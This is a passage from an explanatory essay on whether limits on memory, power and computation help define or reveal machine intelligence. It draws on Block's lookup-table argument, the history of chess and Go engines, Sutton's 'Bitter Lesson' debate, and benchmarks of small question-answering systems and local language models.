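For 100 tests this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 tests it is about 1 in 10^27. Storing only half the conversations doesn't help much either, because it saves just one bit of input.

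Shieber concludes that if a machine keeps passing tests of about a minute, it almost certainly has a general capacity to converse and is not relying on an exponentially large store of replies. This conclusion holds only if the judge asks questions that the machine's builders could not predict, so a rehearsed demonstration does not support it.

He also says that this does not prove the machine intelligent. It answers Block's objection but leaves room for others. For example, he describes a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. The program needs almost no memory or computation, and nobody would call it intelligent. Limiting these resources therefore rules out the table but doesn't guarantee that a machine is doing its own thinking.

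### Does it matter that nobody can build the table?

Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. If a definition implies that some imaginable object is intelligent when it plainly is not, the definition is wrong, whether or not anyone can build the object. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that the limit on information holds even then, but he grants the logical point. He thinks passing the test is very strong evidence of intelligence but not part of what "intelligence" means.

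The head-sized table could also be quick and use little energy. If economy of space, time and energy made behaviour intelligent, this table would be intelligent. Yet Block still calls it a toaster, and the commenter who mentioned the keyboard agreed that putting the table into a human-sized body would change nothing. People who share this judgment object to how the table works. Resource use matters to them because, in the real world, it would reveal that a system was using a table.

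The definition of intelligence can include a limit on resources. Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with suggesting that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an "exponential explosion of search". A search grows exponentially if each additional step of the task multiplies its size, say by ten. Block reports that Dennett accepted this amended definition.

Block's first objection is that the amendment concedes his main point, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. His second is that the condition is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion long enough to get through a conversation, some reduced version of the table might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that become hopeless on long enough problems.

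Block's third objection is that a resource limit would still admit other unintelligent machines. He imagined a computer that works out a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. The resources it needs would not have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and Block thought it arguably unintelligent. This is the weakest of the three objections, and Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far. A simulation of a person contains at least as much processing as the person does, so it has the richness that the table lacks.

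The ambiguity is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence. It matters much less for judging real machines, because the universe could not store a full table for even a minute of conversation, on any plausible estimate of its capacity.

### Exponential cost and a factor of a thousand

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom p4wnc6 cited in the Watson thread, argues that it matters to philosophy whether the resources a computation needs grow exponentially or polynomially. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A finite table can reproduce any conversation of limited length, so in principle it can compute the same replies as a person. The two differ in how the resources they need grow. On p4wnc6's reading, efficiency is what separates the programs people are willing to call intelligent from the table.

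A computer that performs a billion steps a second can solve a problem of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second if the method needs the square of the size, or 10,000 steps. If the method needs 2^100 steps, the same computer takes about 40 trillion years.

A machine that draws a thousand times a person's power is a different case from the table, because a multiple measured at one moment doesn't show how power use grows as the problem gets longer. If the machine were a table, a thousand times as much storage would let it handle only ten more characters, or two words. As a pure table, Watson's 16 terabytes could cover only about 47 characters of English, roughly half the length of the clue about Chicago's airports.

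One can test whether a machine relies on exponential search by giving it longer and longer problems and measuring how much computation each one takes. If every additional word multiplies the computation by the same factor, the method will soon fail on any hardware. If doubling the length only doubles or quadruples the computation, the machine is not using exponential search, even if short problems already take a great deal of computation.

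Constant factors can also be large for reasons other than crude search. Ian Parberry, another computer scientist cited by p4wnc6, considered what it would take to simulate a brain on an ordinary computer. The two work so differently that the computer may need many operations to imitate one event in the brain. As p4wnc6 describes the analysis, Parberry doubted that engineers could build a computer fast enough to make up for this, and he treated that as an argument against machine minds. It is at most an argument against building them by imitating a brain event by event, which a program need not do.

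### How much a big machine reveals

What remains of p4wnc6's argument is the inference that a very large machine is more likely to use a crude method.

As an invented example, suppose an observer initially thinks a crude method and an efficient one are equally likely, and that 90% of crude machines with this ability would fill a room but only 30% of efficient ones would. On seeing a roomful of servers, the observer should raise the probability of a crude method from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the observer learns that the machine has to answer within three seconds, and that this deadline would make 80% of efficient machines fill a room too. The probability falls back to about 53%, because the deadline could also explain the machine's size.

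An observer can infer far more about how a machine works if the machine is small. Consider a pocket calculator that multiplies any two eight-digit numbers. There are 10^16 such pairs, and a table of all the answers would take up about 66 petabytes, some 4,000 times Watson's memory. The calculator doesn't have that much storage, so it must be working the answers out. A warehouse full of computers isn't necessarily using a table, because a compact program can also run on a large machine.

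This asymmetry supports part of what p4wnc6 wanted. If a machine answered unrestricted questions with modest memory, that would be strong evidence that it represented knowledge compactly, but we would only lack that evidence if it needed a thousand times as much memory.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) explains precisely why resource use is separate from behaviour. He works with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and treats a machine's behaviour as the output it gives for each input. A trait is any set of machines. He calls a trait semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every machine that computes the same function has it too. He calls all other traits syntactic, including runtime and memory management.

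Behaviour cannot settle whether a program has such a trait. Suppose a program answers within a million steps, and we add a loop that makes it count to a billion before each answer. The new program gives the same output for every input, but it no longer answers within a million steps. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell the two programs apart. The same reasoning applies to whether a program is a table, since a table and an ordinary program can compute the same function.

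This is consistent with Shieber's claim that conversation alone can rule out a table, because Fox and Shieber make different assumptions. Fox's machines have unlimited memory, whereas Shieber takes into account that the universe's memory is limited. A real judge can also time the replies, and so has more to go on than their content.

It is sometimes easier to establish how a program is built than to predict everything it will do, which is a good reason to examine the program directly where possible. Fox points out that the number of internal states in a machine is a syntactic trait that anyone can determine by inspection. By contrast, Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do.

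### Must thought be fast?

One commenter in the Watson thread objected that something arbitrarily slow may still be intelligent by any normal meaning of the word. p4wnc6 answered that if a machine took 340 years to reply to each sentence, one should strongly suspect it was not intelligent.

The answer is a fair guess about an unknown machine, since a long delay might mean that the machine is searching a huge list. But it cannot be a general rule, because a program run on a processor with a thousandth of the speed still goes through the same steps and reaches the same answers. Dennett's condition would not exclude the slowed program, because it limits how fast the search grows, not how long each step takes.

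p4wnc6 had a further reason for insisting on speed, which was to treat the Turing test as a possible definition of intelligence. A machine that cannot keep up a conversation then fails by definition. On this view a vast table would count as intelligent if it ran on hardware fast enough to answer in real time, and p4wnc6 accepted that consequence. This runs into the same objection as the power limit did, since faster hardware would make the table intelligent with no change in its entries. Turing himself offered the test only as a sufficient condition, as Shieber notes, so failing it because of slowness would not show that a machine cannot think.

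Speed is much easier to defend as a practical requirement. Fox mentions medicine, autonomous driving and stock trading as areas where time is critical. A machine that takes an hour to recognise a pedestrian cannot drive a car safely, even if it is always correct.

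## Chess and Go: did brute force teach anything, and did it stay expensive?

In May 1997, fourteen years before Watson played *Jeopardy!*, another IBM machine, the chess computer Deep Blue, beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Chabris wrote that month in *Brave New Chess World* that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a person manages about one. Critics called this brute force and doubted that it had much to do with intelligence, much the same complaint later made about Watson.

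Chess and Go are better tests of the complaint than Watson. Programmers kept improving programs for both games for years, so we can check whether strong play continued to need a lot of energy and whether the critics were right about what was missing.

### How a chess program searches

A chess program needs a way to score a position. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that it typically counts a pawn as 100 points, a knight or bishop as 300 to 350 and a queen as 850 to 1,000, then adjusts for factors such as each king's safety. The score alone is a poor guide, because a queen that is about to be captured still counts in full.

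The program therefore looks ahead. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, forming a tree of continuations. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. This procedure is called minimax search.

The tree grows very fast. A typical position has between 30 and 40 legal moves. With 35, looking 12 moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) means examining

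35^12 ≈ 3.4 × 10^18

positions. At 200 million a second, that would take about 540 years.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that the opponent can answer another move by winning a knight for nothing. It can reject that second move without checking the remaining replies, since they cannot make the move any better. If the program looks at good moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. Here that is 1.8 billion, which would take nine seconds at Deep Blue's speed.

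Forward pruning is riskier. The program skips moves that merely look unpromising, so it saves more time but may miss the best move.

Specialists had disagreed about how much deeper search could improve chess machines. Around 1990 Hans Berliner, who built the chess machine HiTech, and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected that a machine searching 14 or 15 moves deep would play far better than any human. In Regan's view, Deep Blue's performance fell between the two forecasts.

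### McCarthy's complaint

A month after the match, John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of AI research, reviewed a book on computer chess for *Science*. In the review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he wrote that such play needed "many millions of times as much computing" as a human player does. He took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about the principles of AI. He had made the same point in a draft, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989), when Deep Thought first beat a grandmaster.

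The draft's title refers to a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy thought researchers had wasted the opportunity. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing.

He named three features of human play that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess:

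1. **Forward pruning.** People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did the same, but programmers dropped the method around 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves. They could afford to examine every move because chess positions have only about 40.
2. **Analogy between positions.** An early Soviet program would reject a move if a similar move had failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed to rescue it. Programmers abandoned this as well. McCarthy complained that the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times each.
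3. **Partitioning.** People often analyse the king's side and the queen's side separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole. McCarthy predicted that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, while programs would be unable to search deeply.

In a footnote he conceded that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its tree.

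To remedy this, McCarthy proposed admitting programs to tournaments only under severe limits on computation. He imagined a computer manufacturer sponsoring an event in which every program had one second per move on the same model of personal computer. He was confident that champion-level play was possible with "enormously less computation" than Deep Blue used. The proposal resembles p4wnc6's later demand for a 150 W Watson, but it limits computation instead of power.

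### McDermott's defence

The computer scientist Drew McDermott defended Deep Blue in the *New York Times* three days after the match ended. In the longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he agreed that the machine was not really intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won.

He rejected the argument that searching "blindly" meant Deep Blue lacked intelligence. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must describe it in terms of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Billions of neurons each perform simple operations, none of which shows any insight.

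When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since players are unaware of most of what their brains do. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mainly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one "just occurs" to the player, and observers call it insight. If they watched a computer check all 10,000, they would call it laborious. McDermott thought grandmasters probably did not search as Deep Blue did, but that whatever they did would look just as blind if a computer did it.

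This is a good answer to people who argued that Deep Blue's way of choosing moves meant its play could not be intelligent. It also casts doubt on McCarthy's figure, because a ratio based on positions examined counts everything the computer considers but only the part of human thought that players notice. The true ratio of computation might be much smaller, and nobody in 1997 could measure it.

McCarthy's main argument still holds because it was about research. He claimed that programmers could have obtained the same play with far less computation and would have learned more by trying, not that search was the wrong kind of process for a mind. McDermott thought that AI advances through many small improvements, and he cited the steady rise of chess programs as an example. Both men could be right, and later developments in chess support each of them on a different point.

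### What the searching taught

The clearest lessons were about chess itself. Programmers have worked backward from finished games to build tables that give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. According to Regan, the tables fill 140 terabytes. They are real lookup tables, of the kind Block imagined for conversation, and are practical because the positions have so few pieces.

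Even a four-piece table surprised experts. Chess players believed that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its king, but the table showed that it could often move away and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against perfect defence. Browne failed at first, studied the ending at length, and then won on the last move the rules allowed.

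Lessons about intelligence are harder to find. The historian Ensmenger (2011) concludes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that computer chess produced few fundamental theoretical insights. He argues that the methods that won tournaments drew researchers away from work that would have applied more widely. Regan is more favourable, pointing to advances in search methods and in making many processors work together, but these are advances in computing and don't explain how people think.

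The incentives did not help researchers learn from chess. McCarthy recalled telling a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to recognising complex patterns in general. The manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. IBM ended the Deep Blue project soon after the match, and Kasparov (2010) thought the company had got the publicity it wanted.

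### Champion-level chess on a phone

McCarthy was right that the same strength of play could come to require far less computation. In August 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won nine games and drew one at the Mercosur Cup, a tournament in Buenos Aires that included grandmasters. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by the maker of the program's chess engine, identifies the device as an HTC Touch HD phone with a 528 MHz processor. The program examined about 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

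On the Elo scale of chess strength, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. A grandmaster needs 2500, and Kasparov's peak was 2851. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) calculates a performance rating of 2938 from the program's results. This figure warrants caution because ChessBase was selling the program and most of the program's opponents were well below Kasparov's level.

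Regan's comparison is better because it depends less on the opponents each player faced. He rates players by how closely their moves agree with a strong chess engine's judgments.

| | Deep Blue, 1997 | Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 30 processors and 480 chess chips | one phone processor |
| Positions per second | 200 million | about 20,000 |
| Result | 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov | 9.5 out of 10 against a weaker field |
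| Regan's rating of its moves | 2850 ± 190 | 2905 ± 165 |

The margins of error are wide, and two programs may count positions differently, but there is no sign that the phone played worse.

In 2011, p4wnc6 asked for a Deep Blue that ran on 150 W. Programmers had apparently already built one by then, without first learning to represent knowledge as efficiently as people do. Pocket Fritz 4 ran on a phone, which uses only a few watts, but it still examined thousands of times as many positions as a person consciously considers. So meeting a power limit does not guarantee the kind of discovery p4wnc6 wanted from it.

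Champion-level play might have been possible even earlier. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 LessWrong post by a user called hippke, estimates how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would have played on old machines. hippke had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, and matched the speeds to those of historical computers. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second. A common desktop processor of 1994, the 100 MHz Intel 486, managed about 70 million. hippke did not run the program on an actual 486, and the tests kept memory constant, which may overstate how well the old machine would have played. But if the estimate is even roughly right, ordinary desktop computers were fast enough to beat Kasparov three years before the match and lacked only the software.

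### Better programs or better chips?

Chess engines seem to have improved through better software as well as faster computers, though some players credited the computers alone. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested this by running a new engine on a phone against a 2006 engine on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. The phone won four games and drew two. The match had only six games, and the article appeared on a site that sells the winning engine, but the result is far from what one would expect if only the hardware had improved.

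hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried to separate the two causes. One test compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while desktop processors of similar price had become about 8 times as fast. The other test used Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s. On the same modern machine, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games to Stockfish 13 and drew the remaining 18. To play at Rebel's level, Stockfish needed to examine only 20,000 positions a move against Rebel's 16 million.

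| Period | Faster hardware | Better programs | Share of Elo gain due to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2021 | 8 times | about 32 times | 30% to 50% |
| Mid-1990s to about 2020 | about 200 times | about 800 times | 23% |

In both periods, the factor from better programs was about four times the factor from better hardware. The last column varies because extra computation adds fewer and fewer rating points as play gets stronger. The hardware column measures speed, so it doesn't show how much less electricity a game takes.

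Regan credits much of the programs' improvement to two techniques. With late move reductions, the program ranks the moves in a position, searches the most promising ones to full depth, and searches the rest less deeply. With null moves, it tests what would happen if the opponent moved twice in a row, and stops exploring that line if it would still be far ahead. Both techniques can miss things that a full search would find.

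They therefore belong with forward pruning, which McCarthy said programmers had wrongly abandoned. With alpha-beta pruning alone, each further move of depth multiplies the work by about six, but Regan reports that late move reductions can bring this factor below two. Looking 12 moves ahead takes about 2 billion positions at a factor of six and about 4,000 at a factor of two. The practical gain is much smaller because some of the lines that get a shallow search turn out to matter, but it is in the direction McCarthy predicted.

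Chess programs make less use of his other two mechanisms. They save a move that refuted one line and try it first in neighbouring lines, which is a modest form of analogy, and they store positions they have already analysed. Regan describes nothing that resembles dividing the board into parts.

People still argue about which limits to use when judging progress. In *The future of computer chess*, a forum thread from October 2025, one poster wanted to see modern programs run on the home-computer processors of the 1980s. The poster argued that a real advance in algorithms should fit into 64 kilobytes, and that anything that needs more may be an advance in hardware. Another replied that by this reasoning there had been no software progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s had much better machines than Alan Turing. This second poster also pointed out that a 2020 version of Stockfish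 easily beat a leading engine of 2005 on the same hardware with a thousandth of the time.

The reply is right about computation, but the first poster asked about memory, and a judge who sets a limit has to choose which of the two matters.

### Go without partitioning

McCarthy expected Go to expose the weakness of brute force. A Go board has 361 points, so a player can have up to 361 possible moves. At 361 moves per turn, there are about 17 billion possible sequences of four moves, compared with 1.5 million in chess at 35 moves per turn. He wrote that programs would have to use forward pruning, and that partitioning was "absolutely necessary for Go". He said Go programs were weak because nobody knew how to make them partition well.

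In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international Go titles. It used two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of parameters:

- The policy network looked at a position and gave each possible move a probability of being worth playing. It learned from games by strong human players and then improved by playing against itself.
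- The value network estimated which side was likely to win from a given position.

A search used these together, repeatedly following promising lines through the game tree and mostly exploring moves that the policy network rated highly. It evaluated the position at the end of a line by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough playout of the rest of the game. If the policy network leaves ten serious moves in each position, looking four moves ahead involves 10,000 sequences instead of 17 billion.

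So McCarthy was right that a Go program would need forward pruning. Unlike the programs of the 1960s, AlphaGo learned which moves to ignore, and it rarely discarded a move that mattered.

McCarthy was wrong that programmers would have to work out how to partition the board. AlphaGo's designers did not give it a procedure for dividing the board, analysing the parts and combining the results. Its networks may have learned to do something similar, since much of Go consists of local fights, but if so, nobody had to discover the method first. AlphaGo's success does not settle McCarthy's broader point about the 8-by-32 chessboard, that partitioning lets people cope immediately with an unfamiliar, larger problem.

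AlphaGo soon needed much less hardware. DeepMind (2017) compared the successive versions by thermal design power, the amount of heat a chip's cooling must be able to remove. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Chips used in play | Rated power of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | over 40,000 W |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | about 10,000 W |
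| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | about 830 W (estimate) |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | about 830 W (estimate) |

If each TPU had the same rating as those in AlphaGo Lee, about 208 W, AlphaGo's estimated power fell in about two years from roughly 270 times that of a 150 W person to between five and six times. Actual power would differ, because the ratings are not measurements and leave out the rest of each computer.

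Part of the first drop came from changing the type of chip. The second, from 48 TPUs to 4, came more from changes to the program. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one and dropped the rough playouts, relying on the network to judge positions. DeepMind says the new algorithm made the system much more powerful and efficient.

This saving applies to playing, not to training. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing a great many games against itself, starting from random moves. A blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, estimates that the experiment drew as much power as 12,760 human brains. At 20 W per brain, that is about 255 kW, more than the maximum for all of Watson's servers. This is an outsider's estimate, but it shows that the four chips would be a misleading measure of what it took to create AlphaGo Zero.

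### "The Bitter Lesson" and the reply

Chess and Go became the leading examples in a wider argument about how to do AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), known for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), looked back on seventy years of the field. He argued that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

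Sutton thought researchers had gone wrong by working as if the available computation were constant. If it is, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, but that work is wasted if computation grows enormously soon after a typical project ends. He extended the point to speech recognition, where researchers had also tried to make systems work as they believed their own minds worked. *The Bitter Lesson* says this "proved ultimately counterproductive".

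McCarthy's tournament would have deliberately held computation constant, which is the condition Sutton describes. Both men expected such a limit to push programmers toward building in human ways of thinking. McCarthy wanted this because he thought it would produce science, whereas Sutton thought it produced programs that a larger computer would soon overtake.

AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, is strong evidence for Sutton's view. The best chess programs had relied on scoring rules that experts refined by hand over several decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. The training used thousands of Google's chips, so it is also an example of the heavy use of computation that Sutton recommends.

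The result was different on a slow machine. hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a neural network in the same way, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a Pentium 200 from the 1990s. Stockfish 8, which uses hand-built scoring rules, reached the same level with about half the computation. The difference is small and only an estimate, but it fits Sutton's reasoning that human knowledge is most useful when computation is scarce.

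The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He accepted that Sutton had many good examples but disputed that more computation with less built-in knowledge had always won. He objected that people had put their knowledge into the design of the successful systems. For most machine-learning problems, he wrote, "a human is needed to design a specific network architecture" (quoted in a reader's comment headed *Rodney Brooks*, 2019). In *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), the data scientist Katherine Bailey summarises the point by saying that search and learning needed human ingenuity to succeed at all.

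AlphaGo Zero bears this out. Its designers gave it no human games to learn from, but they decided to merge the networks, drop the playouts and keep the tree search. Sutton could accept this, because he objected to building in knowledge about how people play Go, not to using knowledge about how to build a learning system. But Brooks's point rules out a cruder lesson that some readers took from Sutton, that researchers need only wait for bigger computers. So do hippke's chess figures, in which programs improved by a larger factor than processors did.

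Bailey also had her own complaint, close to McCarthy's. According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), she allowed that Sutton might be right about the narrow tasks the field uses to measure itself, but she thought the purpose of research was to understand intelligence in a useful way. In her view, training a new model from scratch for every such task, which takes a lot of money and energy, does not serve that purpose. Wins in chess and Go cannot settle this disagreement, because she and Sutton want different things from the research.

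### Limits as a research target

Chess had something like McCarthy's tournament all along. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* says the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. A programmer therefore cannot raise a program's rating by adding processors. The limit was much looser than one second a move, but it rewarded better programs, and programs became hundreds of times more efficient.

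It is harder to say how much of that the limit caused. Engine makers also wanted to win unrestricted championships, where efficiency helps even on a large machine, and to sell software for home computers and phones. Kasparov noted in 2010 that a $50 program could crush most grandmasters. Those motives may have been enough without any special rule.

A more certain benefit of equal hardware is that it shows where an improvement came from. If two programs run on the same machine for the same time and one wins, the difference is due to the program. Deep Blue's and Watson's victories could not separate the program's contribution from the hardware's. A laboratory that wants to know whether it has found a better method should make at least some of its comparisons with equal hardware and time, even if its main project uses all the computation it can get.

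McCarthy hoped the limit would produce economical programs and also lead researchers to the mechanisms of human thought. Chess and Go only partly support that second hope. Forward pruning returned in both games, but programmers recovered it in chess by testing shortcuts in search, and in Go by training a network with a very large amount of computation. Neither effort began with a study of how people choose their moves.

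Go also shows that it matters whether a limit covers training or only play. A strict limit like McCarthy's on total computation would have ruled out AlphaGo Zero, because its training took so much. The same kind of limit on play alone would have allowed the program and favoured it over the earlier versions, because it could play strong Go with less computation.

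## Language models on small computers

In the Watson thread, p4wnc6 also dared researchers to answer natural-language questions on a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory. If the computer was too slow, they were to find a way around that rather than build a bigger one, which p4wnc6 called "inherently uninteresting". p4wnc6 expected success to require software with something like the brain's efficiency. The dare limited only the computer that answers the questions, not the amount of computation used beforehand to prepare its program.

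### EfficientQA and its memory limits

A competition in 2020 set limits tighter than p4wnc6's. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which was held at a leading machine-learning conference. Eighteen teams submitted 39 systems to answer questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers from Wikipedia. Each system had to contain everything it needed, and the organisers counted its full size on disk, including code, stored text and model parameters. A limit on disk size differs slightly from p4wnc6's limit on working memory, since a program may unpack compressed files before it runs.

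One track had no size limit, one allowed 6 GiB (about 6.4 GB) and one allowed 500 MiB (about 524 MB). In the fourth track, the winner was the smallest system that could answer 25% of the questions correctly. The table shows the winners by automatic scoring.

| Track | Winner | Matched a reference answer | Definitely correct, according to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Microsoft | 54.0% | 65.8% |
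| 6 GiB | Facebook AI | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook AI | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| Smallest (about 29 MB) | University College London and Facebook AI | 26.8% | 32.5% |

The human ratings are higher because automatic scoring rejected answers such as "around 930 BCE" when the reference answer was "about 930 BCE". The human ratings also changed two of the winners. Another Facebook system came first with no size limit, at 67.4%, and a system by the Korean company NAVER came first under 500 MiB, at 42.2%.

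The 6 GiB limit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The leading systems in both of the larger tracks searched Wikipedia for relevant passages and used neural networks to find or write an answer. Watson followed the same general plan, but in these systems trained networks performed most of the functions of its many scoring components. To save space, Facebook's team cut the collection from 26 million passages to 18.8 million, shortened the list of numbers that represents each passage from 768 to 256, and compressed the text. A Japanese team left out passages from Wikipedia pages with fewer than 40 views a month and reported no loss of accuracy.

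The 500 MiB limit forced bigger changes. The team from London and Facebook had a program write 2.3 million questions and answers in advance. Given a new question, their system found the most similar stored question and returned its answer. The 29 MB version worked the same way with only 40,000 generated pairs. The stored list resembles Block's table of replies, though it can be far smaller because it doesn't need an entry for every possible wording. The strict memory limit therefore led the team to use something much like the stored answers that p4wnc6 thought such limits would rule out.

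In a sample of 100 questions, the larger version of the method got 50 wrong, 47 of them because it picked the wrong stored question. For example, it confused "don't it make you feel like dancing" with "you make me feel like dancing". NAVER's system came closer to the kind of efficiency p4wnc6 wanted. It used one small network to both find and read passages, and kept only 1.2 million of Wikipedia's 21 million passages.

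The organisers also supplied a language model that kept all its knowledge in its parameters. It took up 5.65 GB and answered 28% of the questions correctly, barely more than the winning 29 MB system, which was about 200 times smaller. In 2020, storing text or ready-made answers was therefore a much more compact way to answer these questions than training a model to remember the facts.

The organisers then matched the winning systems against people. Five teams of trivia enthusiasts first played the organisers' own systems, and only two teams outscored them. The best team, which included professors and trivia champions, went on to a final of fifty questions with up to three rounds for each:

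1. One person, answering instantly, played the 500 MiB system.
2. If neither side was right, the human team had thirty seconds to confer and played the 6 GiB system.
3. If both sides failed again, the team could also read search results and played the unrestricted system.

People had a clear advantage in the first round, where most questions ended. The computers had a slight advantage in the second, which included only questions that both sides had already missed. Four questions reached the third round, and the people got one, naming Ethiopia's second-largest city. So by 2020 a system well under 12 GB could compete with strong players at short factual questions, but it could do little else.

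### A million queries

Language models have since made small computers useful for much more than trivia. In the 2025 study that produced their accuracy-per-watt ratio, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models that could run on a personal machine, using Nvidia, AMD, Apple and SambaNova chips and about a million queries. Half the queries were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, and about 38,500 came from two examination-style tests. A reply to a ChatGPT prompt counted as a success if another language model rated it at least as good as the reply from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

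The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7% of these queries. This figure counts a query as answered if any of the 20 models gets it right. A 12 GB computer could not hold all 20 at once, and nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% on an Apple machine with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which would fit in 12 GB after compression, answered about 60%.

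The 88.7% also deserves caution because the paper gives conflicting figures for the reasoning questions. In the main results, at least one local model answered 88.3% of them, but in a breakdown by occupation the share is 63.0%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute most of the 5.3-fold gain in accuracy per watt since 2023 to better models, but the computers they compared also gained memory. The 2023 machine had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the 2025 machine had 128 GB, which let it run a model with two and a half times as many parameters. The comparison shows that personal computers became more capable, but it doesn't show how much more a developer could do within a fixed amount of memory.

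Accuracy per watt can also favour a weak system that draws little power. On a subset of the queries, an iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B drew 9.5 W and got 38.0% right. Its accuracy per watt was about three times that of gpt-oss-120b on the Apple desktop, which got nearly twice as many right. The ratio is useful for choosing a model and a chip for a battery-powered device, but it should not be used to rank systems by intelligence.

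### Models that fit in 12 GB

The clearest evidence that developers have met the challenge is Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists the models' memory needs and test scores. The memory column below covers the compressed parameters and the intermediate results a model stores while processing a text of about 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

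| Model | Memory (text only) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 GB | 60.0% | 43.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.4 GB | 69.4% | 58.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.9 GB | 77.2% | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.3 GB | 85.2% | 84.3% | 89.2% |

The 12B model leaves about 4 GB for everything else on a computer with 12 GB of memory. The scores are the developer's own and probably come from the uncompressed models, though the Gemma team says that compression has minimal impact on quality. A device may need more memory than the table suggests. *Less Is More* (2026) describes building a mobile app that offered the E2B model, a 2.6 GB file, only on phones with at least 8 GB of memory.

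Larger models still do better on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the 12B model scored 5.2% and the 31B model 19.5%. But p4wnc6 asked for a machine that could answer natural-language questions, and a model that does well on graduate-level science surely qualifies.

Models of this kind also come close to the 150 W limit. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) measured the power a consumer graphics card drew while running models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model fifteen prompts, from one-line factual questions to requests for several paragraphs, and repeated the set three times.

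| Model | Average power | Energy per prompt | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63 W | 99 J | 0.28 J |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 104 W | 361 J | 1.20 J |
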